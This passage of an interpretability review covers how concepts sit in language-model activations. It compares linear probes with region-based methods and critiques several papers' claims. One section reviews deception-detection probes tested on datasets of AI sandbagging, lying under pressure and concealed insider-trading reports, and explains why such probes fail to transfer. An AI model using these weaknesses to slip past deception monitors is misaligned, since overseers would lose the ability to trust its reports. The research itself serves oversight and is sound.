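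By the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues compared two directions, one whose sign flips under negation and one that tracks truth regardless of it. At layer 7, the first explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the second about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and after that the second dominated. The model seems to compute the XOR in these layers, after which one direction is enough. A probe that fails at one layer may therefore succeed a few layers later. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting cities in a longer list, truth became readable only in later layers.

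### Circles, spokes and features carried by size

A linear probe also fails when a feature depends on the size of a projection but not its sign. Suppose three clusters lie along one axis at −2, 0 and 2, and the feature is present in the two outer ones. Any threshold misclassifies at least one cluster, and ranking examples by their position on the axis gives an AUC of 0.5. Ranking them by the square of their position perfectly separates examples with the feature from those without it.

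In a related case, some language models place the days of the week on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use this circle in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

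A straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any single day, or any run of consecutive days such as the weekend, from the other days, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A line can produce 44 of the 128 possible labellings of seven points on a circle. But if the seven means are affinely independent in the full activation space, a probe that uses all the dimensions can produce all 128. A probe for "Monday" can therefore succeed whether the days form a circle, form seven unrelated clusters or have one direction each.

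Engels and colleagues point out that the circle is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace. Methods that read or change two directions at once can therefore handle it.

They also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that these shifts are small. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, with no meaningful positions between them.

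Their experiment on uncertainty resembles the three-cluster example. They wrote prompts that favoured one of two days to varying degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the prompts became less certain, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. Distance from the centre therefore encodes certainty about the day. No single direction in the plane can measure that certainty for all seven days, because a direction that points outwards for Monday points inwards for the days on the opposite side. Other dimensions of the activation might still encode certainty linearly.

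Gupta and colleagues also found some evidence for fixed directions. In 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 radii. The researchers then made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the scatter came from context, which moved all seven days largely together. The displacement from Monday to Tuesday was therefore roughly the same in very different contexts, as in the worked model when every cluster contains both labels.

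### Whether nonlinear probes find more

If many concepts followed the XOR or size patterns, nonlinear probes should clearly outperform linear ones. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared linear probes with small two-layer networks for 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. It averages the activations over each passage, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, and trains each probe on 700 passages with the concept and 700 without it.

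Both probes were near chance on five concepts that depend on particular words and constructions, including causation, contrast and hedging. The nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one on all five, by 0.008 to 0.18 AUC. Agarwal concludes that the models represent these concepts poorly rather than nonlinearly.

Agarwal set aside six concepts as exceptions in Llama and Gemma, and five of the same six in Mistral, because the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by at least 0.03. Two of them, legal formality and the density of negation, are also among the five on which the nonlinear probe supposedly did worse, and the two claims can't both be true. The other four (frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference) belong to a group of six moderately difficult concepts, with an average AUC between 0.70 and 0.90. A single direction may therefore miss the most when a concept is moderately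 easy to read, rather than when it is nearly unreadable.

The evidence that the hardest concepts are missing is also weaker than it looks. A nonlinear probe can imitate a linear one, so when it scores up to 0.18 lower, the drop must come from overfitting, and a probe that overfits this badly can't show that a concept is absent. The benchmark also creates the negative examples for these five concepts by removing or replacing words such as "because" in the positive passages. These changes have little effect on an average over hundreds of tokens, so a concept could be easy to read at those words but barely detectable in the average.

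### Why a probe may fail on a new dataset

A probe that works on one dataset can fail on another for at least three reasons. The concept may be missing from the new activations, the probe may have relied on a spurious cue in its training data, or the concept may have a different direction in the new cluster.

Retraining the probe on the new dataset tests whether the layer lacks the concept. If the retrained probe also fails on held-out examples, the layer doesn't contain the concept in a linearly readable form. If it succeeds, either the original probe relied on a spurious cue or the concept's direction differs between clusters. Researchers can remove a spurious cue by changing the original training data, for instance by using the same wording for both classes. The corrected probe should then transfer without training on the new dataset. If the direction differs between clusters, this correction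 won't help, and the probe needs examples from the new cluster.

Black and colleagues cite an early warning about local directions from work on BERT. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a direction could suggest one clear concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. A researcher who looked at only one collection would have had no reason to doubt the first label. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" and attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection.

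### Transfer of truth probes

Researchers have tested probe transfer most thoroughly for the concept of truth. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using three models and seven datasets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred between similar general-knowledge tasks but usually failed elsewhere. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

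Azizian and colleagues' most relevant experiment left out whole clusters. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small nonlinear probes, and a component that chose between them, didn't improve the result. Both approaches did worse because they had no examples of correct answers from the new task, not because a single direction is too simple. When one linear probe was trained on all seven tasks, it did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes.

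"Orthogonal" in their title is too strong. They call directions near-orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, but two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Correctness is also an awkward concept to probe for, because a probe could score well within one task by recognising hard questions, and the signs of a hard biology question may not resemble those of a hard arithmetic problem. Some of the failure may therefore come from probes relying on spurious cues.

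*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. Probes trained on simple statements generalised well, and more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes transferred well to logical variations of the same statements and less well to harder question-answering datasets.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They wrote true and false statements of five types (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) and trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one type worked well on the other four, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one,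 which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general truth direction exists.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the joint probe alone, because the probe was trained on examples from every dataset in the test. If ten datasets had unrelated truth directions, all of length 1 and at right angles, the sum of the ten, scaled back to length 1, would still have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each of them. It would therefore separate true from false in all ten, though less strongly than ten separate probes would. On an unrelated eleventh dataset, it would do no better than chance. Ying and colleagues mention that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and suggest this could explain why steering with a general direction slightly reduced the model's accuracy. It would be more informative to train a probe without sycophantic lies and then test it on them.

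Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare two probes. The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions equally, even those in which the activations hardly vary. They weight each dimension by the variation in the test data:

similarity = w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), in data with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes nearly contradict each other. The weighted similarity is +0.83, because they agree on the only axis that matters. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that a concept has two directions.

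The arrangement also changes during training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the final stage that turns the model into a chatbot, and 0.62 afterwards. The probes were trained on the same kinds of statements both times, so a cue in the statements probably doesn't explain the drop. The concept seems to have partly split into two.

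### Transfer of deception probes

Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained on lies about geography, science or history in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each probe separated lies from honest answers on the other two subjects with an AUC of 1.0. But the prompts that produced the lies followed the same template in all three subjects, so the probes may have detected the template. Changing only the topic can't rule this out, so *Rift* recommends a stricter test in which a probe is trained on one format of deception and tested on another.

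Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on others, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and reports that concealed insider trading. They then restricted the probe to some of the 100 principal components of the training activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. In one version, a language model read examples for each component and chose the components that seemed likely to generalise. In another, they searched for the components that worked best on labelled examples from the new dataset. In both versions, the probe's weights came only from the role-playing data.

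| Test dataset | Original probe | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with labels from the test dataset | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The last column shows that the concept wasn't missing, since the same 100 components contained enough information to detect deception in both datasets. For insider trading, the language model's choices are good evidence of a spurious cue. The model had no access to the test data, yet removing the components it rejected closed 78% of the gap to the best selection. For sandbagging, the same method closed only 25% of the gap, so the direction may actually differ in that dataset.

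The search with labels is less conclusive, although Yoo and Skapars take it to show that a small transferable subspace exists. Even if the deception directions in the two datasets were unrelated, their weights would have the same sign on about half of the 100 components by chance. A search that kept only those components would find a probe that works on both datasets. Their test on held-out examples doesn't rule this out, because the agreement would also hold for new examples from the same datasets.

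Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. They trained each probe on simple factual statements, paired with one instruction to be honest and one to be deceptive. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using a few examples from three of the datasets, raised this to 0.721. When they instead chose the best instructions for each dataset from those they had about specific kinds of deception, the average was 0.797, but this figure is somewhat inflated because they chose after seeing the results.

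Probes trained on each dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The gap between 0.797 and 0.993 could mean that each kind of deception has its own direction, or that the near-perfect probes learned cues specific to their datasets, since their training and test examples came from the same source. On one dataset, about lying under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it scored honest responses above deceptive ones more often than not. As with negation, a score well below chance suggests that the probe picked up something relevant but with the wrong sign.

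Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception concern them and use a matching probe for each. This amounts to choosing a direction for each cluster by hand, which region-based classifiers and probes on Jacobian centroids try to automate. Either way, someone has to know in advance which clusters matter, and a new form of deception may not fall into any of them.

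## Methods that describe concepts by regions

Several methods describe concepts by regions computed from labelled examples, a large sample of activations, or the network's weights. Depending on the method, a region can be a zone around labelled examples, a cloud of activations, a set of inputs that share one affine map, or all the activations that lead to the same next word.

### Concept Activation Regions

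Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) made an early proposal to replace a concept's direction with a region in *Concept Activation Regions*. They started from the concept activation vector, another name for the w of a linear probe, and argued that training need not make a user's concept linearly separable. For example, the last layer of a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows has to separate the four classes with flat boundaries, but it isn't trained to separate striped animals from plain ones. In two dimensions, the four classes could form the XOR pattern, with the striped ones at opposite corners of a square. This is less of a problem in a wide layer, where four clusters are usually affinely independent.

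Crabbé and van der Schaar require only that examples with and without the concept fall into different clusters, however many there are. For an activation h, they compute a density:

density(h) = average of κ(h, p) − average of κ(h, n)

Here p runs over the examples with the concept and n over the examples without it. The kernel κ measures closeness, for example as e^(−|h − p|²/(2σ²)), where σ sets how quickly κ falls with distance. The concept's region is wherever the density is positive. Suppose the concept is present at −2 and 2 on a line but absent at 0. No linear probe can separate these points, but with σ = 1 the density is 0.36 at both outer points and −0.86 at 0. In practice, the region is found by fitting a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel, which needs to store only some of the examples.

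Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds, using concepts such as loops in digits and the colours of wings. Each classifier learned from 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it. The kernel classifiers were more accurate than linear probes on new examples, especially in the last layers. They attribute this to those layers having fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder. If they are right, the advantage should shrink in a language model whose residual stream has thousands of dimensions.

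They also calculated what fraction of each class falls inside a concept's region. The correlation between this score and the true fraction of examples with the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the usual score based on concept activation vectors. The usual score counts how often a small step along w raises the probability of the class, so it depends on the later layers. The region score only counts how many examples the classifier puts in the region, so any accurate classifier, including a linear probe, will give a high correlation. Neither the region nor its score shows whether the network uses the concept.

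The concepts in these tests also follow directly from the classes; for example, every 8 has a loop. Near the output, a concept's region may therefore be little more than a list of class clusters. A kernel makes such lists easier to learn, but it doesn't help with a cluster missing from the training data. In the earlier worked model with four training clusters, giving each activation in a new cluster the label of the nearest training mean would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 65% for the linear probe.

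In their medical example, flat boundaries were enough. They trained a network on records of men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it, then tested whether its last hidden layer separated five standard cancer grades. The classifiers used a linear kernel, so each "region" was one side of a flat boundary, and they were 90–100% accurate.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, find regions without labelled concepts. They model a layer's activations as a large number of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and its own main directions of variation:

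x = μ_k + W_k·z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of cloud k, W_k is a matrix with ten columns, and z is a list of ten numbers that gives the activation's position within the cloud. The noise varies independently in each coordinate. A single cloud of this kind is called a factor analyser, so the whole model is a mixture of factor analysers. Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves gives an equivalent model, so single columns have no fixed meaning. The model determines only the ten-dimensional space they span.

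To assign an activation x to a cloud, the method calculates the probability that each cloud produced it:

share of cloud k = π_k·p_k(x) / (π_1·p_1(x) + π_2·p_2(x) + …)

where π_k is the overall weight of cloud k and p_k(x) is its probability density at x. The nearest centre doesn't always win. Suppose one cloud has its centre at (0, 0), with a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and another of equal weight has its centre at (5, 0), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. The point (3, 0) is closer to the second centre, but the first cloud gets 82% of the share because it stretches in that direction. Borders between such clouds are generally curved, unlike the flat faces of a polytope.

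Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve mixtures to activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds per mixture. They trained each mixture on 100 million activations from text in the Pile. They used K-means clustering to set the initial centres, then adjusted the whole mixture by gradient descent to make the activations as probable as possible.

This procedure does not use the network's later weights or its output. The clouds are activation clusters with an explicit shape, so they need not match linear regions or stable regions. They cover only the kinds of activation found in the training text, but the method still assigns an unusual activation to some cloud, even if none fits well.

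Some clouds are narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others cover a broad theme such as film genres. Directions within a cloud often separate finer meanings. In the "National" cloud, one direction makes "League" and "Football" more likely as the next word, and another does the same for "Commission" and "Congress". Gemma's clouds were mostly narrow and organised by word, whereas most of Llama's were broad even with 32,000 clouds. The number and kind of clouds therefore depend on the model and on the size the researcher chooses.

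A broad concept can also cover several neighbouring clouds. For example, "emotions" covers separate clouds for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 670 clouds with its three nearest neighbours. The model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Shafran and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen clouds, so it is unclear how many of these matches are due to lenient judging.

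### Whether the mixtures find what the model uses

Unlike most clustering studies, this one also tested whether changing the regions' variables changes the model's answers. The tests come from a benchmark in which researchers replace part of one prompt's activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. If that part carries a city's continent, for example, the model's answer about the continent should change accordingly. Three of the four tasks concern a city's continent, country and language, and the fourth concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

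The table gives accuracy in percent. The masking baseline uses labelled examples to choose which coordinates of the activation to replace. Distributed alignment search, a stronger supervised method, learns a subspace to replace.

| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Masking baseline | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
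| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the masking baseline on five of the eight tasks, all five about cities. But in a control experiment in the paper's appendix, Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser that treats the whole space as one region, and it did equally well on the city tasks. So the mixtures' advantage on those tasks didn't come from dividing the space into regions.

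The multiple-choice task is better evidence for regions, because the single factor analyser reached only about 35% on both models. The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit of regions, because the single analyser had only as many directions as one cloud, while the full mixture had far more to choose from. Giving the single analyser more directions would be a fairer test.

The comparison with sparse autoencoders is uneven too. For these tasks, Shafran and colleagues fitted small new mixtures to the benchmark's training prompts and reported results for the best of four settings, whereas the autoencoders were trained on general text. The mixtures also needed labels at the last step, where the masking method selected which of their variables to replace.

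In a separate steering test, they moved an activation part of the way towards a cloud's centre:

x → (1 − α)·x + α·μ_k

The models continued the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the cloud. The median score was about twice that of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method. Each method steered towards its own concepts, so some of the difference may be due to how easy those concepts were to describe and write about.

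### Jacobian centroids

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, keep the linear probe but apply it to a summary of the local affine map instead of the activation. For a part of the network with local Jacobian J, they compute the Jacobian centroid:

μ = Jᵀ·1

where 1 is a list of ones. The result is the sum of the rows of J, which is also the gradient of the sum of the outputs, so a single backward pass is enough to compute it. In the earlier four-region network, which has one output, the centroids are (0, 0), (1, 1), (−2, 2) and (−1, 3). Every activation in a linear region has the same centroid. The term comes from geometry, where μ is one of the weighted centres that define the regions, and it can lie outside its own region. The hypothesis is that a network's features are directions among these centroids.

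For one hidden layer, there is a simple way to see what a probe can read from them. The centroid is a sum over the units that are on:

μ = (sum of a₁)·w₁ + (sum of a₂)·w₂ + …

where wᵢ and aᵢ are unit i's incoming and outgoing weights. A linear probe on the centroid is therefore a linear classifier on the activation pattern, with restrictions on the weight it can give each unit. This is close to Sharkey's suggestion of looking for directions among activation patterns instead of clustering them.

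Adding the rows can also cancel out a network's response to its input. If a network has two outputs, x and −x, the rows of its Jacobian are 1 and −1, and the centroid is 0, the same as for a network with constant outputs. The sum is especially arbitrary when the outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, because rotating those coordinates changes the centroid even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

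### The argument against reading activations alone

Walker and colleagues support their method with a lemma that two sets of inputs to a ReLU network can be distinct features only if their activations are linearly separable at some layer, but that this separability isn't sufficient. The second claim is correct, because a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the network's output.

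The proof of the first part has a gap. It reasons that the two sets must have different activation patterns, that some unit must therefore be on for only one set, and that this unit's hyperplane must separate them. The last step fails if the unit is on for only part of its set. Let one set contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and take this network:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

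h2 = ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

The output is 1 throughout the first set and 0 throughout the second. But h1 is on only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (−1, −1), so neither unit alone separates the sets. The hidden activations are still linearly separable, because h1 + h2 is above 0.5 only for the first set. If a threshold on the output separates two sets, they are linearly separable in the last hidden layer, because the output is an affine function of that layer. Without such a threshold, the sets may not be linearly separable there, for example when one set gives outputs of −2 and 2 and the other gives 0.

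### Experiments with centroids

The main experiment used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Walker and colleagues gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the type of clothing. They trained networks to classify the clothing, then trained linear probes to read the colour from either the activations entering the last two layers or the centroids of those layers. Probes on activations could read the colour even when it was random, but probes on centroids could read it only to the extent that it helped to classify the clothing.

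We would expect this result if centroids leave out information that the last two layers ignore. However, the type of clothing could also explain it. When every type has its own colour, a probe that detects the type also detects the colour, whether or not the network uses colour. Training on matched colours and testing on shuffled ones would distinguish these explanations.

Walker and colleagues call the random colour "spurious" because the network doesn't use it. Centroids might not remove other spurious cues, such as a prompt template shared by all the lies in a dataset, because the network may respond to them.

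Walker and colleagues also compared the two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, at the MLP block of its twelfth layer. They computed difference-of-means directions from probable and improbable text, then used them to classify true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The centroid directions transferred better, which they take as evidence that centroid directions capture the action of producing a true statement. But the directions came only from differences in probability, so better transfer could also mean that centroids mix truth and probability more than activations do. Training probes on several kinds of true and false statements, then testing them on a kind left out, would be more informative.

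Centroids may be more useful for narrowing down which units matter. Walker and colleagues took a prompt that should continue with "an apple" and measured how much its centroid changed when they removed each unit in one MLP block of GPT-2 Large, one at a time. A unit that earlier research had linked to the word "an" ranked in the top 0.2% by size of change.

The method takes longer than the paper's main text suggests. The main text gives a 10–15% increase in the time needed to extract the vectors, but the appendix lists 2,329 seconds for the Llama centroids, about five times the 470 seconds for the activations.

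### Laguerre cells

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept by the word the model is about to produce. The output layer gives each token j the score w_j · h + b_j, where h is the final activation, and the concept "dog" is the set of final activations for which the token "dog" has the highest score. The boundary between any two tokens is flat, so each of these sets is convex. Ma and Wolfinger describe them as Laguerre cells, which assign each point to the weighted centre with the smallest value of

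|h − c_j|² − ν_j, where c_j = w_j/2 and ν_j = b_j + |w_j|²/4

Multiplying this out gives |h|² minus the token's score, so the highest-scoring token always has the smallest value. A category such as "pet" is a union of cells.

The weights determine these cells exactly, but the cells aren't linear regions of the network, because a single affine map produces the scores everywhere. They also group activations by the predicted next token, which may differ from what the text is about. For example, after "She took her sick puppy to the", the activation may lie in the "vet" cell even though the text is about a puppy.

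To test the definition, Ma and Wolfinger trained linear probes to separate words for animals from words for plants, and words for events from words for thinking. They represented each word by its Laguerre cell, by its final hidden vector, or by its output vector w_j after whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. The table gives the average error over 500 random samples of words.

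| Model | Words | Whitened output vector | Hidden vector | Laguerre cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | animals, plants | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Phi-2 | events, thinking | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-2-2B | animals, plants | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | events, thinking | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Pythia-70M | animals, plants | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
| Pythia-70M | events, thinking | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
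| Gemma-3-270M | animals, plants | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Gemma-3-270M | events, thinking | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

Laguerre cells had the lowest error in five of the eight comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny. In the first row, each run tested about 32 words, so an improvement from 0.121 to 0.111 means about one fewer error every three runs. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.05. The 500 runs also drew on the same 93 animals and 48 plants, so the large number of runs doesn't show that the difference would hold for other words.

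It is also doubtful that the test compares regions with vectors. A probe needs a list of numbers, so Ma and Wolfinger represent a cell by a "lifted point", which is normally the cell's centre c_j with |c_j|² − ν_j appended as an extra coordinate. Substituting their formulas for c_j and ν_j reduces that coordinate to −b_j. Many language models have no output biases, so the coordinate is zero and the probe's input is just the original output vector scaled by one half. In those models, the test compares output vectors with and without whitening.

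### The "domination" claim

Ma and Wolfinger also use the cells to look for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". They define a domination score:

D(j → k) = ν_j − ν_k − |c_j − c_k|²

According to the theorem, if this score is positive, the cell of token k lies inside the cell of token j. That can't be true of two non-empty cells, because cells in a partition don't overlap. The proof covers only the centre c_k, which can lie outside its cell. For example, in one dimension with no biases, w_j = 4 and w_k = 2, the score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, but token k still wins for every negative h because 2h is then greater than 4h.

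The score might still be a useful measure of how words are related. With no biases, it simplifies to

D(j → k) = ½·(w_j · w_k − |w_k|²)

so it rises with the similarity of the two output vectors. Reversing the tokens changes only the last term, which means that the token with the longer vector always has the higher score over the other. Any hierarchy the score detects without biases must therefore come from the lengths of the vectors.

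The large-scale test doesn't separate hierarchy from ordinary similarity. Ma and Wolfinger counted a word such as "dog" as correct if its score under "animal" was higher than the average score of random words, so "dog" could pass just by being similar to "animal". Accuracy was above 95% for all four categories in Gemma-3-270M, but in Gemma-2-2B it was 57% for animals, slightly below the random baseline of 58%. Comparing the score of "dog" under "animal" with the score of "animal" under "dog" would test the hierarchy directly.

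### The Geometric Lens

To interpret activations in earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger run each one through the rest of the model while restricting every attention head to the current token. They call this the Geometric Lens, and take the highest-scoring next word as the activation's meaning. The simpler logit lens applies the output layer directly to an earlier activation. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a different prompt and uses the model's continuation to interpret it.

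They compared the Geometric Lens, Patchscopes and the logit lens on prompts with a distracting introduction. In one prompt, Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world, and the model is asked for the city where the Louvre is located. The models named one of the distracting cities more than 90% of the time, but reading the activation at layer 20 often recovered the right city. In Phi-2, the Geometric Lens found "Paris" for 56% of the prompts about Paris, compared with 55% for Patchscopes and 5% for the logit lens. For Berlin, the figures were 49%, 13% and 0%. Across four models and three cities, the Geometric Lens was always best or tied for best, although its accuracy ranged from 6% to 61%.

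The lens can therefore reveal information that the final answer omits. Ma and Wolfinger argue that it gives the true meaning of an activation, because the weights determine which word each linear region leads to. But in the real model, later layers also use information from other tokens, and the lens shows what the model would predict without it. A linear region also may not lead to a single word, since the boundary between two predictions can run through it.

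### Combining features

Clustering gives each activation only one label, so it can't group a photograph of a duck on a sunny day with both other ducks and other sunny scenes. Concept Activation Regions avoid this limit because each concept has its own region and regions can overlap. However, someone has to supply examples of every concept, and the regions don't show how "duck" and "sunny" combine to produce the activation.

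The mixtures allow some combination of concepts within each cloud. A duck cloud could have one direction for sunlight and another for water, but a dog cloud would need its own sunlight direction, unconnected to the one for ducks. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of object and 10 conditions, and all combinations occur. A mixture with one cloud per kind of object then needs 1,000 centres and 10,000 directions for the conditions.

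Steering towards a centre has a related problem. Moving a duck's activation halfway towards a cloud of "sunny" activations also halves the part that represents the duck. This loss was hard to see with the prompt "I think that", which contained almost nothing to preserve. When Shafran and colleagues added the centre instead of moving towards it, the average score in one test fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

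Sparse autoencoders instead build every activation from one shared list of directions. The same 1,000 objects and 10 conditions need only 1,010 directions, and a duck in sunlight still uses the duck direction. This works if sunlight shifts the activation in the same way for every object. If it doesn't, the autoencoder needs extra directions for particular combinations.

An autoencoder also divides activation space into regions. Each feature turns on above some threshold, and while the set of active features stays the same, the reconstruction is an affine function of the activation. Neighbouring regions share most of their directions, whereas each component of a mixture model has its own.

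Shafran and colleagues compared how accurately the two methods reconstruct activations. They write that the autoencoders had lower error in every setting, but their figures show otherwise. With 32,000 clouds, the mixture had lower error at two of the four layers:

| Layer | Autoencoder error | Mixture error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 |
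| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

Replacing each activation with the nearest K-means centre gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's error, so the directions within clouds capture information that a cluster label leaves out.

They also judged how much of each reconstruction a person could interpret, weighting its parts by their length. The average was 96% for mixtures and 29% for autoencoders. But a mixture's reconstruction has only two parts, the centre and the position within the cloud. The position counted as interpretable if the activation's nearest neighbours in the cloud shared a concept that the most distant members lacked, whereas each autoencoder feature had to match its own short description. The mixture's score therefore doesn't show that people could interpret its ten local directions separately.

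It remains unclear how local those directions are. Shafran and colleagues report that adding a cloud's direction to an activation outside the cloud often still promotes the expected words. This observation is only qualitative, but it suggests that some of the directions work more widely than the model implies. Gupta and colleagues' result for days of the week also suggests this, since changing the day moved activations similarly in very different contexts. Matching the directions for one concept across many clouds would show how often a single shared direction could replace them.

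Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on Jacobian centroids, so that its features describe combinations of local maps. Walker and colleagues did this for DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. The resulting features predicted the classes of new images better than features learned from activations. The autoencoder still uses the same list of directions for every input, so this method still assumes global directions, but in the space of centroids.
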